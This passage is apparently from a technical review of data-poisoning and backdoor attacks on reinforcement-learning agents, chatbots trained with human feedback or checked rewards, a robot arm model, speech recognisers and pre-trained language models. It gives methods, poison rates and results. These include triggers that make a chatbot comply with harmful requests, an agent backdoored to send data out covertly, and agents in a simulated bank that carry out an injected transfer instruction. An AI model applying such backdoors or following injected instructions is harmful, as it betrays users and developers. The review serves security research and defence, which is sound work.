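Neural Cleanse, which needs no training data, searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards one particular output. It found something close to the grey square in the agent with a targeted backdoor, but it failed on the agent with an untargeted backdoor, whose trigger does not favour any single action.

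### Why a fixed false reward can fail

Suppose an agent is learning to drive a simulated car with *γ* = 0.99, and an attacker wants it to turn right whenever it sees the trigger. Turning right takes the car off the road, to a state worth 0. Going straight leads to a state worth 10. With false rewards of +1 and −1, the two actions are worth

turn right: 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

go straight: −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

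The false rewards favour turning right by 2, but the discounted future rewards favour going straight by 9.9, so an agent that has learned these values correctly will still go straight. A single wrong move in an Atari game often does little harm, which may be why the fixed reward was enough there.

The attacker could use +5 and −5, which would be just enough in this example. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) argue in *SleeperNets* that no fixed amount works for every task, because the false rewards also count towards the future reward that the agent is trying to maximise. In one of their examples, the agent can reach a goal by a short route or by one that takes an extra step. The goal is worth as much as one false reward, and the attacker poisons a share *β* of all steps. Once the agent has learned the target action, every extra step is another chance to collect a false reward. The longer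 route becomes the better choice when the discount *γ* is greater than 1 − *β*, so with a discount of 0.99 this happens once the attacker poisons more than 1% of the steps. The agent then takes the longer route even when no trigger is present, and its owner may notice.

SleeperNets adapts the false reward to the situation. The attacker lets the agent finish an episode, such as one complete drive, before altering anything. By then the rewards that followed each step are known, so the attacker can estimate what the future was worth and subtract it. In the simplest version, the false reward at a triggered step is

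1 − *γV*(*s*′) for the target action, and 0 − *γV*(*s*′) for any other.

When the agent adds the discounted future back in, the two terms cancel, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action is worth 0, however good or bad the consequences are. In the driving example, going straight now earns a false reward of −9.9, which cancels the 9.9 it would have gained later. The attack also makes a matching correction to the reward just before the triggered step, so the values of ordinary states stay the same. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best strategy for this altered task always takes the target action when the trigger appears and otherwise follows the best strategy for the real task. The proof assumes exact values, which the actual attack has to estimate.

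They tested the attack on six simulated tasks and compared it with a version of TrojDRL that does not control the agent's actions.

| Task | Target action | Largest share of steps poisoned | Success of SleeperNets | Success of TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | move right | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Q*bert | move right | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Car racing | turn right | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% |
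| Merging on a highway | merge right | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Robot car with obstacles | accelerate | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Trading Bitcoin | bet everything on a fall | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% |

Agents poisoned with SleeperNets also kept at least 96.5% of the normal return in every task. The racing agent poisoned with TrojDRL kept only 26.6%, so it would have been unlikely to pass a test.

The perfect scores make the attack look a little more reliable than it was, because they are averages of three runs at the best of several settings. On the highway task, the attack was much less reliable with smaller false rewards, succeeding between 28.5% and 99.3% of the time. An agent can also take the target action without causing a disaster. The trading agent could reverse its bet the next day, so a trigger that appeared once exposed it to a single day's price change.

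SleeperNets assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer on which the agent trains and can read and rewrite its records after every episode. That is far more access than an outsider gets by posting an image on the web. An intruder with that access might find it easier to steal the agent or corrupt it openly, though neither would leave a hidden backdoor in a product its owner still trusts. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems from other networks, which would make the attack harder whatever rewards it used.

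They also recognised that the size of the false rewards could give the attack away. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), reports that in Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and their version of TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A program that flags any reward outside the possible range would catch these without raising false alarms. Many training programs routinely clip rewards to a fixed range. In the paper's worked example, in which the target action throws away a long series of future rewards, clipping defeats both attacks.

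This range check needs the fewest resources of any defence in the literature on these attacks, but the same paper shows how to get around it. In its attack, Q-Incept, the attacker searches the stored episodes for steps that led to high returns, adds the trigger to what the agent saw, and changes the record of what it did. If the agent drove straight and stayed on the road, for example, the altered record shows the trigger and a right turn, followed by the same good outcome. The agent learns that turning right works well when the trigger is present, and the range check misses the attack because every reward stays within its normal range. Q-Incept reached a 100% success rate in several environments. It still requires a break-in, and a developer who kept an independent log of the agent's actions could find the changes by comparing the log with the training records.

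### Human preferences

Reinforcement learning is also used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. A dishonest annotator can influence what the reward model learns without directly changing the chatbot's weights or rewards.

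In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated such an annotator. They took a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful, added a secret word to some of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those comparisons so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They wanted the chatbot to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the word was present.

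Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at picking the safer of two answers fell from about 75% to 44%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model now rated the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change, even when the researchers raised the poison rate to 10%.

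The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In both, the backdoor appeared only when they altered about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100. Altering 3% was enough if they trained for twice as long or limited the attack to one harmful topic. When the attack worked, the secret word affected even requests and subjects absent from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned examples without reinforcement learning did not produce as general a backdoor.

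The method resists poisoning partly because the attacker cannot choose or label the answers that the chatbot writes in the last stage. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that it tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. They doubt that poisoning 5% of the comparisons is practical. A lone annotator would have to supply one comparison in every 20. A group of accounts might manage it if a company automatically trained on its users' ratings.

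Rando and Tramèr also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the poisoned prompts in both stages of training. Having a second annotator label each comparison would be an obvious safeguard, but they did not test it. Searching for harmful prompts would not help much, because developers collect such prompts on purpose to teach models to refuse them.

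### Rewards that a program checks

Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. Nobody's opinion enters into the reward, so there is no annotator to corrupt. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can still poison the problems. (The abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

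They did not change the checking program, but added 200 items to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, a poison rate of about 2%. These items tied the reward for a correct solution to compliance with a harmful request. The checker tests only the solution, so it rewarded compliance without detecting it.

The researchers tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on poisoned mathematics problems, the models gave harmful answers to between 64% and 76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 9% to 25% before training. They improved at mathematics about as much as they did with clean data, and their behaviour on requests without the trigger was nearly the same. A small model trained to write out long chains of reasoning was no safer, and the attack worked slightly better when its reasoning was longer.

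Guo and colleagues found that the attack depended on the number of poisoned items and hardly at all on the size of the training set. In Rando and Tramèr's results, however, the poison rate seemed to matter more than the total number of poisoned prompts the model was trained on. The two experiments differ in too many respects to settle the question. In Guo and colleagues' own comparison of training methods, human feedback was again the hardest to poison. They attributed this to the weak signal that reaches the model through a poisoned reward model, whereas a program that checks answers gives a full reward every time.

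They tried four defences, two against harmful requests in general and two designed for backdoors. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 68.9% of the time without a defence and between 56.5% and 61.5% with one. The two backdoor defences worked much better against a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples, cutting its success rate from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5%. The researchers think reinforcement learning changes the model's general way of responding, while ordinary fine-tuning creates a shallower association that is easier to disrupt.

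This attack looks most vulnerable to inspection of the training data, which none of the four defences involves. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect than a single word. Harmful requests also stand out among mathematics problems, so a simple content filter might catch many of the poisoned items. The most likely victim is a developer who downloads a public problem set and trains a model on it without reading it.

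The backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than its success rates suggest, because people can often get harmful answers from these models without poisoning them. On one standard set of harmful requests, the trigger alone worked on 59% with the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, while an existing method of rephrasing requests persuasively worked on 76% with the original model. Combining the two raised the rate to 90%. A backdoor might be more useful in a model with much stronger safeguards, but Guo and colleagues did not test such a model.

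### A robot arm that freezes

To attack a chatbot, attackers need to get data into a company's training set, whereas in open-source robotics, hobbyists and laboratories share recordings for others to train on. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested what a few bad recordings can do. Their robot learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations, a common way to train robots, rather than from rewards. As in reinforcement learning, the result is an agent that turns observations into actions.

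The model, smolVLA, receives pictures from two cameras, the positions of a robot arm's joints and a written instruction, and it outputs movements. Bühler and Schutera recorded 400 demonstrations in which a person guided an inexpensive arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square. They set 80 aside for testing and trained three models on the other 320, adding zero, one or three poisoned recordings. In each poisoned recording, the instruction began with a trigger word and a single fixed position replaced the arm's movements.

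They ran each model 120 times on the real arm, 30 times with a normal instruction and 90 times with the trigger word somewhere in it. A run counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned recordings added to 320 clean ones | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

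With one poisoned recording, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the job. With three, less than 1% of the training data, it went to the fixed position and stayed there. The word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, though in training it had appeared only at the beginning.

In the top row of the table, an unfamiliar word nearly halved the success rate of a model that nobody had poisoned, so part of the fall in the second row is ordinary confusion. The results of an unpoisoned model that succeeds only half the time can also vary a lot by chance over 30 runs. The complete failure after three recordings is much harder to attribute to confusion or chance, especially as the arm adopted the attacker's position. But the experiment covered one robot doing one task in one room, with one trigger word, and the attack only stopped the arm. It did not test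 whether an attacker could make the arm do something dangerous on command.

It is also unclear how the number of poisoned recordings an attack needs would grow with the dataset. Bühler and Schutera note that a community collection for LeRobot, the software library they used, held about 22,900 recordings. If the attacker needs to supply 1% of the data, they would need about 230 recordings. If the number stays nearly constant, as experiments on poisoned pre-training text suggest for language models, a handful might be enough. Nobody has tested either possibility on a collection of that size.

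An attacker could easily contribute to such a collection, since it depends on recordings from strangers and the poisoned ones can be made without a robot. Bühler and Schutera propose auditing datasets and searching for abnormal movements, but they did not test any defences. Their own poison would be an easy first test, because each poisoned recording repeats a single camera image throughout while the instruction asks the arm to move a brick, and anyone who played the video would see that nothing happens.

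## Speech recognition: a system taught to mishear one recording

A speech recogniser turns a recording of any length into a sequence of words, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for each picture. *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to poison a speech recogniser's training data so that the system mishears one particular recording. The attacker does not alter that recording, and the system still transcribes almost all other speech correctly.

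### From sound to words

Aghakhani and colleagues attacked a hybrid recogniser, which combines a neural network that identifies speech sounds with a statistical model of how those sounds form words. Commercial products such as Amazon's Alexa still used this design when the researchers published the final version of their paper in 2023.

The software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, commonly 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a list of numbers describing its mix of frequencies. For each frame, the neural network then gives a probability for each of a fixed set of states, which are roughly the successive parts of a word's sound. In the paper's example, "eight" has five states and "nine" has three. Finally, a decoder uses these probabilities and the order in which states can follow one another to search for the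 most probable path through the states, and takes the words from that path.

Suppose someone says "eight" over six frames, and the network's best guesses are 8₁ 8₂ 8₃ 8₄ 8₄ 8₅. To make the system output "nine", the attacker needs a whole sequence of wrong guesses, such as 9₁ 9₂ 9₂ 9₂ 9₃ 9₃, whereas an attack on a single image needs only one wrong answer. If the network misreads only one frame, the other five will probably still lead the decoder to "eight". If it misreads all six but the guesses are in an impossible order, the decoder still cannot find "nine".

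Developers also usually train these systems from scratch, so the features the poison depends on change during training. The same problem made a single poisoned image ineffective when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers.

### How the attack works

The attacker chooses the target recording and the word he wants the system to transcribe it as. He then counts how often each state occurs in ordinary recordings of that word and picks a sequence of states in similar proportions. When Aghakhani and colleagues instead picked a random sequence in a valid order, the attack's success rate fell from 83.3% to 60.0%.

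Each frame of the target then becomes a small poisoning problem of its own, which the attacker solves by feature similarity, as in clean-label attacks on images. If he wants the network to read a frame as 9₁, he takes training frames that really are in state 9₁ and adds noise to them until their features surround those of the target frame. The last layer's boundaries are straight, so if all the poisoned frames are on the 9₁ side, anything between them is too. The attacker looks for the noise that minimises

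average over *m* of ‖*f*ₘ(*t*) − *p*ₘ‖² / ‖*f*ₘ(*t*)‖²

where *t* is the target frame, *f*ₘ(*t*) is its list of features in network *m*, and *p*ₘ is the average of the poisoned frames' features in the same network. The networks are substitutes that the attacker trains himself, because he can't see the victim's. After adjusting the noise, he trains new substitutes from scratch on the poisoned data and adjusts it again, for up to 20 rounds. With one substitute network the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time, and with eight it succeeded 86.7% of the time.

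The attacker does not change any labels. A poisoned recording of "nine" keeps the transcript "nine".

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used TIDIGITS, a collection of recordings of people reading digits aloud, with 8,623 recordings for training. Aghakhani and colleagues chose 30 recordings of single digits and tried to make the system transcribe each as a different, randomly chosen digit. On average they altered 25 seconds of sound out of more than four hours, or 0.17%. But those seconds were spread across about 388 recordings, so an attacker who had to contribute the recordings would need to supply about one in 22. The system's accuracy on other speech fell from 98.8% to 97.8%.

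They also ran 15 trials on Speech Commands, which has 105,829 recordings of 35 single words.

| Test | Success, digits | Success, Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the network and the training data | 86.7% | – |
| Attacker does not know the network | 83.3–86.7% | 73.3% |
| Attacker knows neither the network nor the clean training data | 86.7% | – |
| Target played in three simulated rooms | 33.3–73.3% | 20.0–60.0% |
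| Target played in a real room | 73.3% | 33.3% |

There were so few trials that a difference of three percentage points on the digits amounts to a single recording. Hiding the network from the attacker made almost no difference, perhaps because all the networks were small and built alike. Aghakhani and colleagues also trained a different recogniser on the poisoned Speech Commands data. It had 4.5 million parameters, about 17 times as many, and converted sound to words in a single network. Only four of the 11 attacks that had worked on the hybrid system worked on this one. Longer targets were also harder to attack. The attack replaced both digits of a two-digit recording in 75% of trials, and all the digits of a three- or four-digit recording in 60%.

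In a listening test, 23 English speakers transcribed poisoned recordings and wrote down the original words for 87.1% of them. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that checking the training data by ear would not stop the attack. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it asked people what words they heard, not whether anything sounded wrong. The noise was brief, but in the altered frames the speech was on average less than twice as powerful as the noise. When the researchers used a model of human hearing to make the noise less audible, the attack's success rate fell to 43.3%, and a stricter limit reduced it to zero.

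The attack's precision also limits its use. The poisoned systems recognised other recordings of the two digits involved at least as well as recordings of the remaining digits. Aghakhani and colleagues imagine a user saying something harmless that the system transcribes as "open the door". They do not report whether the attack would work if the same speaker repeated the word, and nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. The attack seems better suited to sound that repeats exactly, such as an advertisement or a recorded announcement.

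### Triggers that people cannot hear

Unlike the attack on one recording, a backdoor needs a trigger in the sound, and people nearby may hear it. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that louder triggers are more effective but easier to notice.

Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, avoided this problem with a tone of 21 kilohertz, which is too high for people to hear. They added it to recordings from Speech Commands and changed the labels to the word they wanted, "on" or "off". They report a 100% attack success rate with less than 1% of the data poisoned. With a long tone, even 20 poisoned recordings gave a high success rate. They tried three small networks. One had an attention layer, which weighs some parts of the recording more heavily than others, and was harder to poison. They also report that the tone worked through the air on an Android phone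 running an app they had modified.

A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the attack needs more than 42,000 samples a second. The Speech Commands recordings have 16,000 samples a second, so Koffas and colleagues converted them to 44,100. They acknowledge that this rate is unusual for speech recognition, although some public services accept it. A system that samples at 16,000 would never receive the tone. The conversion may have made the backdoor easier to learn, because the converted recordings contained nothing above 8 kilohertz except the trigger.

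Other researchers have used background noise, or changes in pitch or timbre, as triggers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) also describes WaveFuzz, which adds faint noise to the training data without changing the labels, but it is designed to make the model perform worse in general.

### Passing as another speaker

A speaker verification system decides whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Users enrol by providing samples of their speech, usually long after the developer has trained the system on other people's voices. Because the victim isn't in the training data, an attacker can't simply relabel poisoned recordings with the victim's name.

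*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) describes an attack that divides the poisoned samples into clusters and gives each cluster a different trigger sound. The trained system accepts these sounds as the enrolled user's voice, even if the attacker knows nothing about that user. *MASTERKEY* (2023) aims for a single trigger, similar to normal speech, that opens any account. Its experiments covered six verification models and 310 people who were not in the training data, and included tests through the air and over the telephone. The paper concludes that the attack is feasible in practice.

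### Large speech models

Aghakhani, Koffas and their colleagues attacked speech recognisers with between about 55,000 and six million parameters. Current speech models have hundreds of millions or billions. Some are audio-language models, which take in sound directly and can answer questions or call other software as well as transcribe.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues found in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) that a person's own voice can act as the trigger in such models. The attacker doesn't have to alter the victim's audio but must control the fine-tuning, like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. He first trains the model to tell speakers apart while it transcribes. He then fine-tunes it on other people's speech with correct transcripts and on the victim's speech with false ones, so this attack does change labels.

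The researchers' main target was the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program to train the models to replace whatever she said with "I am hacked". They then tested the models on recordings of her that they had not used in training.

| Model | Dench's recordings replaced | Other speakers' recordings replaced | Word errors on a standard test, before | Same, after |
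|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |

The two Qwen audio-language models would be hard to pass off as normal, because on FLEURS, the standard test in the table, they gave the "hacked" message for 26.1% and 19.5% of recordings by unrelated speakers. Whisper made about twice as many word errors as before on the same test, which a careful buyer might also notice. The attack was weaker against four other actors, succeeding on Whisper between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time.

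Krčo and colleagues also tried to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not". This worked for 35.0% of the usable recordings and nearly tripled Whisper's errors on FLEURS. In another version, Whisper was meant to end her transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000, and it did so 93.2% of the time. The researchers passed some of the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. The share of these cases in which the agents made the transfer ranged from 47.9% for Claude Haiku to 82.3% for Claude Opus. Little marked the instruction as suspicious, since it arrived as part of the user's own message.

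There is still little evidence on large models. Krčo and colleagues tested five voices from one collection. They also cite 2026 work by Lin and colleagues, who planted backdoors in audio-language models using added noise and altered speaking speed as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) poisoned four speech models with synthetic speech and found that more poison made the backdoor more reliable but lowered accuracy on clean speech. No published experiment appears to show whether an outsider could poison the pre-training data of a large speech model, or whether such a model could learn to mishear one chosen recording as the small recognisers did.

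### Defences

Aghakhani and colleagues did not test any defences. They point out that most methods for filtering out poison need data known to be clean, which a developer may not have. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes a filter that learns from the poisoned dataset itself. It compresses each recording to a short list of numbers and looks for separate clusters among recordings with the same label. The filter did better than two existing defences on one audio dataset. It might have more trouble separating poison that differs from clean speech for only a fraction of a second.

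According to Krčo and colleagues, an earlier attack on Whisper used environmental sounds as triggers, and software that detects which parts of a recording contain speech could mitigate it. Such software cannot help when the trigger is the speech itself. Against their own attack, they tested further fine-tuning on clean data and two programs that disguise a speaker's voice. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked for two of the actors.

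| Defence | Whisper, Dev Patel | Whisper, Naomi Watts | Qwen 3B, Dev Patel | Qwen 3B, Naomi Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated speech | 2.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on similar recordings of other people | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target's voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Voice disguised by shifting its frequencies | 7.3% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
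| Same, attacker prepared for it | 74.0% | 99.1% | 90.4% | 97.4% |

Fine-tuning Whisper on any of the clean datasets tested almost eliminated the backdoor. In Qwen, fine-tuning reliably removed it only when the data included the target's voice with correct transcripts. A defender who doesn't know the target can't ensure that the data includes that voice.

Disguising the voice protected well against the attack until the attacker added disguised recordings of the target to the poisoned data. The other program, which generates the speech again in an entirely different voice, reduced the success rate to 0.6% or less, but an attacker who had added such recordings raised it back to between 52.6% and 90.5%. A backdoor trained this way may respond partly to the disguise. If so, the backdoor would also affect other people who used the same program, and the owner would be more likely to notice it.

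## Language models: the study of 250 poisoned documents

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network learns to predict text during pre-training, mostly from pages on the public web, where outsiders can plant poisoned documents.

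The threat from data poisoning depends on how much poison an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that the requirement is closer to a fixed number of documents than a fixed share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford University and ETH Zurich, planted the same backdoor in models of four sizes with 250 documents each, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If an attacker needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text.

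### The earlier belief in percentages

Researchers had already planted trigger phrases in language models through their training data, in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace et al., 2021) and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023). According to Souly and colleagues, Wan's group needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words as negative. But studies of poisoned fine-tuning data often reported only the percentage of the data that was poisoned, and none of those that Souly and colleagues review had tested what happens when the amount of clean data changes.

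The closest predecessor to the 2025 study was *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether an attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents or the number. Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study.

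### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a short made-up tag that served as the trigger, and then random tokens. A model that learned the connection would produce gibberish when the tag appeared in its prompt and write normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and they repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

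They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning. The measure was perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Sensible text has a low perplexity because each word makes the next fairly predictable. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 passages, with and without the tag at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

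The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The perplexities in the table are approximate values from the charts that Anthropic published with the study.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Increase in perplexity with 250 documents |
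|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

In the largest model's training data, a poisoned document appeared about once in every billion tokens, yet the backdoor worked at least as well as in the smallest model. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes were even more alike, and all finished with an increase of about 355 to 460. Without the tag, the models wrote normally.

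Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, and Anthropic's charts suggest why. The charts plot the attack's success, measured by perplexity, against the number of poisoned documents the model has seen so far. Perplexity stays low at first and then jumps. The jump comes after roughly 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 100 to 125 in the two largest. A training run with only 100 poisoned documents ends just before that point. The figure of 250 is the lower of the two numbers that worked, not a threshold, and Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. On these charts, 150 might have been enough for the largest model.

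### Why the number might matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues gave stronger evidence for the pattern than for its cause. One likely reason for it is that clean text, like clean images, almost never contains the trigger, so training on another billion clean tokens does little to change how the model responds to it. If the clean data contained many examples of the trigger followed by sensible text, the proportion of good to bad examples would presumably matter.

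Another possibility is that the attack's success depends on how often training adjusts the weights in response to poison. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. If 250 documents are spread thinly through the data, they cause about 250 such adjustments, however long the run is. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a public family of models whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned items the model had seen. But when they packed more poisoned items into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments. The number of adjustments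 cannot be the only factor, because four were enough when every item in the batch was poisoned. The strength of each adjustment seems to matter too.

The amount of clean text a model had already seen made no difference in this experiment. Souly and colleagues started from copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. With the same training settings, all three copies learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches.

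Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the greater dilution of the poison. The earlier jump in the two largest models fits this explanation. But when the researchers halved or doubled the training text without changing the model's size, the jump still came after about the same number of poisoned documents, which a difference in learning ability cannot explain.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text of which they had corrupted a fraction *ε* and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found that

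Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts *a* = 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near the best setting for clean text, where the error curve is flat, a move of that size raises the error only in proportion to *ε*². The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the large role of rare but informative examples in real text. They used much higher poison rates than people who study backdoors. Under a law of this kind, whatever the exponent, an attacker who adds the same number of bad documents to a larger dataset does less damage. Poison of the sort that makes a model generally worse therefore has to grow with the dataset, while a backdoor apparently does not.

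### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, so that it would answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate. One model, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It refused 93% of harmful requests that contained a similar but wrong phrase.

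They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also taught that model to answer in German after a trigger. For German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^*x*, with *x* = 0.9^*β*

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. Each additional poisoned example makes *x* a tenth smaller, which brings the success rate closer to 100%. To reach 80%, the formula requires 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed, and they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. But it gives an idea of how weakly the requirement depends on the size of the dataset.

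The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the training settings stay the same. When Souly and colleagues made each adjustment to the weights smaller, the number needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would answer harmful requests. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service works.

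*SilentCall* (2026), a later study of agents (language models that can use other software), also found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. It describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned to make a hidden call that sends data to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, a condition the 2025 experiments did not reach, the agent also made the call without the trigger, which would make the attack much easier to notice. Preference data may be an exception, since Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons before their chatbot learned its backdoor.

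### Harder behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model, because it requires no skill or judgement about the situation. Anthropic describes it as a low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the result extends to backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training. Earlier researchers had found such backdoors harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but similarly notes that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

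Another limitation is the size of the models, because even the largest, at 13 billion parameters, is far smaller than today's leading systems. Developers now also often train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a dataset of ten trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up 0.0000042%. The trend shows no sign of breaking down between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but applying it to today's leading systems requires extrapolating far beyond that range.

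Souly and colleagues also put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it through the developer's process for collecting and cleaning text. Anthropic considers this the harder part, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make that page longer. This is a fair reason to question how much the number 250 matters in practice. It also raises the question of whether to count documents or tokens. The study does not settle this, because all its poisoned documents were built in the same way.

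Two studies from 2026 tested more realistic behaviours on even smaller models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short exchanges that praised one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The attack used no trigger. The researchers then checked how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the praised company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

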